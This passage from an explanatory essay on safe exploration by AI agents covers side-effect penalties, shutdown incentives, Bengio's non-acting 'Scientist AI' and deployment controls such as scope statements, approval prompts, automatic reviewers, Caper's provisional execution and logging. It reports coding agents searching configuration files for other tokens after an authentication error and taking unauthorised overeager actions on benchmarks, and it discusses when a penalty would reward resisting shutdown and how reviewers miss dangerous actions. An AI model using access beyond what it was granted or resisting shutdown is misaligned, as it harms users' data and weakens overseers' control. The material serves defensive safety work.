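The constraint limits an average, so it allows disasters in individual cases. If a company ran 10,000 copies of this agent, about 100 could fall into a trap without violating the constraint. The agent also has to know which actions are costly before it takes them. Plaut and colleagues note that the two most relevant methods for learning unknown constraints assume that the agent starts with a safe policy, observes the costs and periodically returns to its starting state. The last assumption fails if, for example, the agent erases the only backup.

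Designers may not think of every harm in advance. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a robot that kicks a credit card under a fridge while crossing a room, because nobody thought to penalise that. His method, attainable utility preservation, discourages side effects without listing them. The agent receives a set of auxiliary goals that it is not supposed to pursue, and pays a penalty for any change in its ability to achieve them. In simplified form, its reward is

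*r*′ = *r* − λ × average of |*Q*ᵢ(*a*) − *Q*ᵢ(nothing)|

where *Q*ᵢ(*a*) is how well the agent could still achieve auxiliary goal *i* after action *a*, *Q*ᵢ(nothing) is the same figure if it does nothing, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose the invoice agent could earn 0.5 points for tidying the project by deleting "old_trials". Its auxiliary goals are to rebuild an old version, compare past results and print an invoice. Deletion lowers its score on the first goal from 0.8 to 0 and on the second from 0.6 to 0, but doesn't affect the third, so the average change is 0.47. If λ is 2, the penalty is 0.93 and the agent leaves the folder alone. If λ is 0.5, the penalty is 0.23 and the agent deletes it.

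Turner found that randomly chosen auxiliary goals were enough to make agents cautious in small grids, and that the method also worked in more complex environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a simulation of cells that live and die by simple rules. He does not present the method as a reliable way to prevent power-seeking.

This kind of penalty can fail if its size is wrong. If it is too small, the agent can accept it and cause the harm anyway, and if it is too large, the agent can't do anything useful. The auxiliary goals may also miss harms such as reading a colleague's private messages, which may leave all the agent's options open and the colleague's files intact. And because the penalty measures the agent's own abilities, it can fail to register when other people lose theirs, as the bystanders do in Yang and colleagues' grids.

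Because the penalty compares each action with doing nothing, it discourages the agent from resisting shutdown. If the operator will switch the agent off unless it interferes, accepting shutdown changes nothing and resisting it brings a large penalty. A penalty for options lost since the start of the task would instead encourage resistance, because the agent could avoid the penalty by staying on.

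Exploration poses a more basic problem for all these penalties. To calculate the penalty for an untried action, the agent has to predict what the action would change, and its predictions are worst in the unfamiliar situations it would explore. Penalties are therefore most useful against damage that the agent can foresee but has no other reason to avoid.

### An AI that explains without acting

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose avoiding the problem by building a "Scientist AI" that learns about the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to explain the available data. The other would use those theories to answer questions, with probabilities that reflect how uncertain the theories are. People could use the system for research, for designing safer AI, and as a guardrail that blocks dangerous actions by other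 AI agents.

LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded in June 2025, is developing the system. LawZero describes agency as depending on intelligence, goals, and the ability to affect the world, and it aims to increase intelligence while limiting the other two. A Scientist AI would therefore learn from a fixed set of data, unlike the knowledge-seeking agents of Orseau and colleagues, which choose actions based on what they can learn from them.

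*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a system might avoid acquiring goals by accident. Its training data would distinguish "someone claimed that X" from "X is true", so that the system learns to explain what people write instead of imitating it. Developers would never select a version of the system for its answers' effects on the world. Separate code would withhold any answer that the system predicts would raise the risk of harm too much.

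Their main theorem bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

*P*(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*

Here, among predictors with randomly set weights, *R* is the largest share that is dangerous at any level of training error. *C* is the most that training could multiply this share. If *R* is one in a billion and *C* is 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers should be small, since serious harm would require many coordinated errors that training never rewards, but they have not measured either.

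The bound covers hidden goals in the predictor itself. It does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or agents that developers build on top of the predictor. Honest mistakes matter for traps, because a single mistake about an irreversible step can cause a disaster.

The project is at an early stage. The safety paper lists requirements for converting the training data but gives no finished algorithm. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and testing the main components. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*, a favourable account from November 2026, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027 and that they will first serve as guardrails.

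One objection is that some knowledge requires intervention, as in the town where watching alone could not show whether money makes people happy. Zitnik (2026) makes a similar point about medicine in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*. A program can check many mathematical ideas almost instantly and at negligible cost, but a biological hypothesis needs laboratory or clinical tests, which are slow, expensive and only partly informative.

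Bengio and colleagues reply that a system can design a good experiment without being an agent. It can predict what each possible experiment would show, and people can choose one and carry it out. The results can then be used in a later round of training. This answers the claim that a Scientist AI could learn only by watching, but exploring is still dangerous because whoever carries out the experiment has to take any irreversible step it requires.

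How much this arrangement slows the search depends on how long each experiment takes. Suppose it takes ten tests in a row, each ruling out half the remaining candidates, to find the right one among 1,024. If each test takes a week and a person needs a day to approve it, approval adds ten days to a search that would otherwise take ten weeks. If each test is a computer command that takes one second and approval takes a minute, the search lasts about ten minutes instead of ten seconds. The pressure to let the system act alone will therefore be strongest in software, where agents already work. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) includes extensions that can take actions among LawZero's current research directions, but the safety case does not cover them.

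## Limiting exploration in working agents

Coding agents already work in real software, and their developers limit what they can access and change. Most of these limits apply regardless of why an agent explores, so a deployer can use them without finding out whether the agent is curious.

### A credentials file nobody mentioned

Suppose the invoice program can no longer download exchange rates because the rates service rejects its key, and the user asks the agent to fix this. In "old_trials" the agent comes across "billing.env.old", which holds the only copy of the password to the company's customer database. The agent could leave the file alone, read it, try the password or delete the file as clutter.

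Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that ran into an authentication error and, without asking, searched configuration files for other access tokens. In *SNARE* (2026), a benchmark of harmless coding requests, agents took unauthorised extra actions in about one task in five. The benchmark's scenarios are designed to bring out such behaviour, so the rate in everyday work is probably lower.

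### Stating the scope

The easiest limit to set is an instruction, such as "Change only the download code, and use no credentials except the exchange-rate key." *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such instructions matter. Each task had two versions, which differed only in whether they stated what the user had authorised. One task was to tidy a folder containing the only copy of some production credentials. The researchers called an action overeager if it went beyond the authorisation and either changed something or read a sensitive location.

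Claude Code took overeager actions in 17.1% of runs without the statement in the prompt and in none with it. Removing the statement raised the rate by 12 to 17 percentage points for every model the researchers compared across agent products. They consider this a problem for benchmarks, because the statement tells the agent a boundary it would otherwise have to work out. The result is useful to deployers, because the statement takes only a sentence or two to write.

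The user has to anticipate what the agent will find. Someone who has forgotten about "billing.env.old" cannot name it in an instruction, although a general rule about credentials would cover it. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code also warns that a boundary can be lost when the program shortens a long conversation to save space. For a hard guarantee, it recommends a deny rule, a setting that blocks matching actions in every mode.

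### Free reading, approval for changes

Many systems let agents read freely and require approval for changes that could do lasting damage. In *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for scientific computing, agents can inspect logs and documentation and edit files in the user's project folders without asking, but they need approval to write elsewhere in the user's home folder or to submit a computing job. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a similar default for Codex, which can read and edit files and run commands in its working folder but must ask before it edits files elsewhere or uses the network. The operating system enforces these boundaries, so they do not depend on the agent's judgement.

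This arrangement lets an agent learn from actions that change nothing and makes it ask before most actions that might lead into a trap. But a file's location doesn't reliably show whether losing it matters. A rule that permits all edits inside the project also permits deleting "billing.env.old", which is stored there. Reading can do lasting harm too, because an agent that has read a password may repeat it in a message or a log. Claude Code's default rules allow an agent to read a project's .env files, which often contain passwords, but block it from printing a working credential.

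Qu and colleagues found much lower rates of overeager behaviour in OpenHands, an agent program that asks before continuing (0.2–4.5%), than in three more permissive programs (5.4–27.7%). For Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone, the rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the program. The programs also differ in other ways, so asking may not explain the whole difference. The scores do not measure whether the agent finished its task, so they do not show how much the extra questions reduce the work completed.

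### Who reviews the requests

Requiring users to approve an agent's actions protects little if they approve everything. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests. The company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers' own files were not at risk, so developers may be more careful in their own projects, but they too are likely to pay less attention as requests pile up.

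An automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. This reviewer is a second language model that sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot argue for approval. It did somewhat worse on 52 overeager actions from real sessions, missing 17% (about nine). With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. It blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

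Codex has a similar reviewer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its use with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer checked the other 720 and refused seven. In separate tests, it refused 90.3% of artificial examples of overeager actions. It would not check whether the agent should read "billing.env.old", because that happens inside the sandbox.

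### Exploring first and acting later

A deployer can also separate exploration from action. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files and runs exploratory commands, then proposes a plan that the user must normally approve before the agent can edit anything. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. This may be because people examine one plan more carefully than dozens of commands, though they can also reject a plan because they prefer another design. However, the agent cannot test a change before proposing it.

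An agent that works in a copy can test changes. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built a system called Caper that makes each command provisional:

1. Caper saves a snapshot of the agent's isolated environment.
2. It runs the command with the network disabled and holds back the output.
3. It records changes to files, attempted connections and any reading of protected files.
4. A second model compares these effects with the user's request.
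5. If the second model approves, the changes stay and the agent sees the output. If not, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

Running the command first helps because its effects may not be clear from its text. For example, "make clean" can delete temporary files in one project and source code in another. Agents using Caper caused harm in 6.7% of 682 tasks, compared with at least 14.8% for each of six existing systems. On 102 tasks with harmful behaviour hidden inside a tool, the rate was 7.8% with Caper and at least 35.3% with the other systems. Caper blocked only 1.0% of harmless versions of those tasks.

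In one recorded case, a script meant to check a project's dependencies read a credentials file and tried to connect to the internet. Caper blocked the script before the agent saw any output. An ordinary rollback, which can restore deleted files, could not have made the agent forget a password it had already seen.

This protection requires a snapshot and another model's judgement for every command. Restoring a snapshot also cannot recall an email or undo a payment, so Caper disables the network. An agent that needs a live service, such as the one for exchange rates, must still take its last step in the real system.

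### Playgrounds for free exploration

Cloos and colleagues propose a much longer period of exploration, a kind of childhood in which an agent plays in a safe world before it starts work. Developers would design this world instead of a list of tasks. The island agents' notes improved results on several later tests, which supports the idea.

The researchers warn that self-direction can conflict with following instructions and weaken oversight of agents. They note that a car on the road or a robot in a factory should not improvise. Training agents only to play could increase these risks, so the researchers want developers to combine it with existing safety methods, isolation and close monitoring. Their playground cut agents off from the internet and from one another, and recorded everything for replay.

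The experienced island agents pursued the goals they received afterwards. This is weak evidence that agents still follow instructions after play, because the goals resembled the agents' earlier activities and none required them to stop exploring. Playgrounds also take money and work. Cloos and colleagues estimate that all their runs used about $8,000 worth of model access, and a realistic copy of a company's systems would take far more work to build than an island. If the copy differs from the real system, the agent may learn things from it that are not true of the real one.

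### Budgets and records

A budget caps the steps or time an agent can use, which limits the risk from exploring and stops pointless activity. Kozachek and Srivastava found that 80.3% of their open-ended runs reached the turn or time limit without writing a file. But under a simple step limit, reading a help file counts the same as trying a stolen password, and the agent can run out of steps before it finds what it needs.

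Deployers can reduce the second problem by giving exploration its own budget, as Ye and colleagues did, so that it doesn't use up steps meant for the task. They can also limit the number of blocked actions instead of steps. In interactive sessions, Claude Code goes back to asking the user after its reviewer blocks three actions in a row or 20 in total.

Recording an agent's actions lets people discover damage and work out why it happened, though it doesn't prevent the damage. A log of typed commands is not enough, because coding agents also have built-in tools for reading and editing files. Qu and colleagues therefore recorded both commands and tool use, along with the state of the files before and after each run. Codex can export records of approvals and tool results, but OpenAI leaves this off by default. It also removes prompt text from the records unless the deployer chooses otherwise,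 since prompts can contain source code and private data. If the agent reads "billing.env.old", a full record may contain a second copy of the password in that file, which the deployer must also protect.

Song and colleagues suggest using empowerment estimates to find the pivotal moments in long records, which take time to review. Logging in to the customer database would probably score highly, because it changes what the agent can see next. Deleting the file with the only copy of the password might score close to zero if the agent never looks for it again. The estimator also learns from many earlier sessions, so its score would be unreliable for a kind of file that did not appear in them. It is therefore better suited to deciding what a person should review first than to deciding what to allow.

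### Steering the model's uncertainty

Developers can also try to change the model's tendency to explore. Rahn, D'Oro and Bellemare (2024), in *Controlling Large Language Model Agents with Entropic Activation Steering*, did this by altering the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it processes text. Their agent repeatedly chose between two buttons with noisy payoffs. Before each choice, the researchers generated 25 replies and calculated *h*, the entropy in bits of the choices they contained. The researchers then calculated a steering vector:

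*u* = (1/*Z*) Σ *h* (*z* − *z̄*)

Here *z* is the list of activations just before a choice, *z̄* is the average of these lists over the same run, and *Z* is a scaling constant. Undecided moments have the most weight, so *u* points from the activations of a settled agent towards those of an undecided one. If a run has two moments, with entropies of 0.9 and 0.1 bits, the sum is the second list subtracted from the first, multiplied by 0.4.

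Adding *u* while Mixtral-8x7B wrote its replies made it explore more and express more uncertainty in its reasoning. Raising the temperature had no such effect. The model still settled on one button, even when both had the same average reward, until its output became too disordered to contain a valid choice.

A deployer who wanted less exploration could try subtracting the vector from the model's activations. This might make the agent commit to a choice sooner, but it would give the agent no reason to stay out of private files. It also requires access to those activations, which customers of a hosted model normally lack. Pan and colleagues later disabled a model's signal for empowerment, which comes closer to limiting a drive for control, but they tested this only in *Little Alchemy 2*.

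### What happens to the credentials file

The table applies the measures to "billing.env.old". The entries for Codex and Claude Code assume their documented defaults, with automatic review in Claude Code.

| Measure | Reading the file | Trying the password | Deleting the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope limited to the download code and the exchange-rate key | Not clearly covered | Forbidden, if the agent complies | Forbidden, if the agent complies |
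| Plan mode | Permitted | Needs review | Needs review |
| Caper | Probably blocked before the agent sees the contents | Cannot connect | Reversed if the second model refuses |
| Codex permissions | Permitted | Needs approval to use the network | Permitted |
| Claude Code's automatic reviewer | Permitted | Should be blocked | Should be blocked |
| Playground with a dummy password | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless |
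| Step budget | Permitted while steps remain | Permitted while steps remain | Permitted while steps remain |
| Full recording | Permitted and recorded | Permitted and recorded | Permitted and recorded |

Most of the measures let the agent read the file. The deployer can prevent this by moving working passwords out of the project or setting a deny rule for files that contain them. But a broad deny rule could also hide the settings file that shows why the exchange-rate key stopped working.

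### The cost of never looking

A developer could go further and train the agent never to look at anything outside its instructions. The agent would leave "billing.env.old" alone, but it would also miss a note in the same folder that the exchange-rate service had moved to a new address. If the user asked it to clear out old folders, it could delete the only copy of the password without finding out what the file was. Agents already tend to miss such things, and Ye and colleagues found that training on tasks alone made models explore less.

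A quick check can be worthwhile even if it rarely finds a problem, especially when missing a warning means deleted data. Claude Code therefore looks for uncommitted changes before a command that could discard unsaved work, and shows the result to the automatic reviewer whether or not the agent has already checked.
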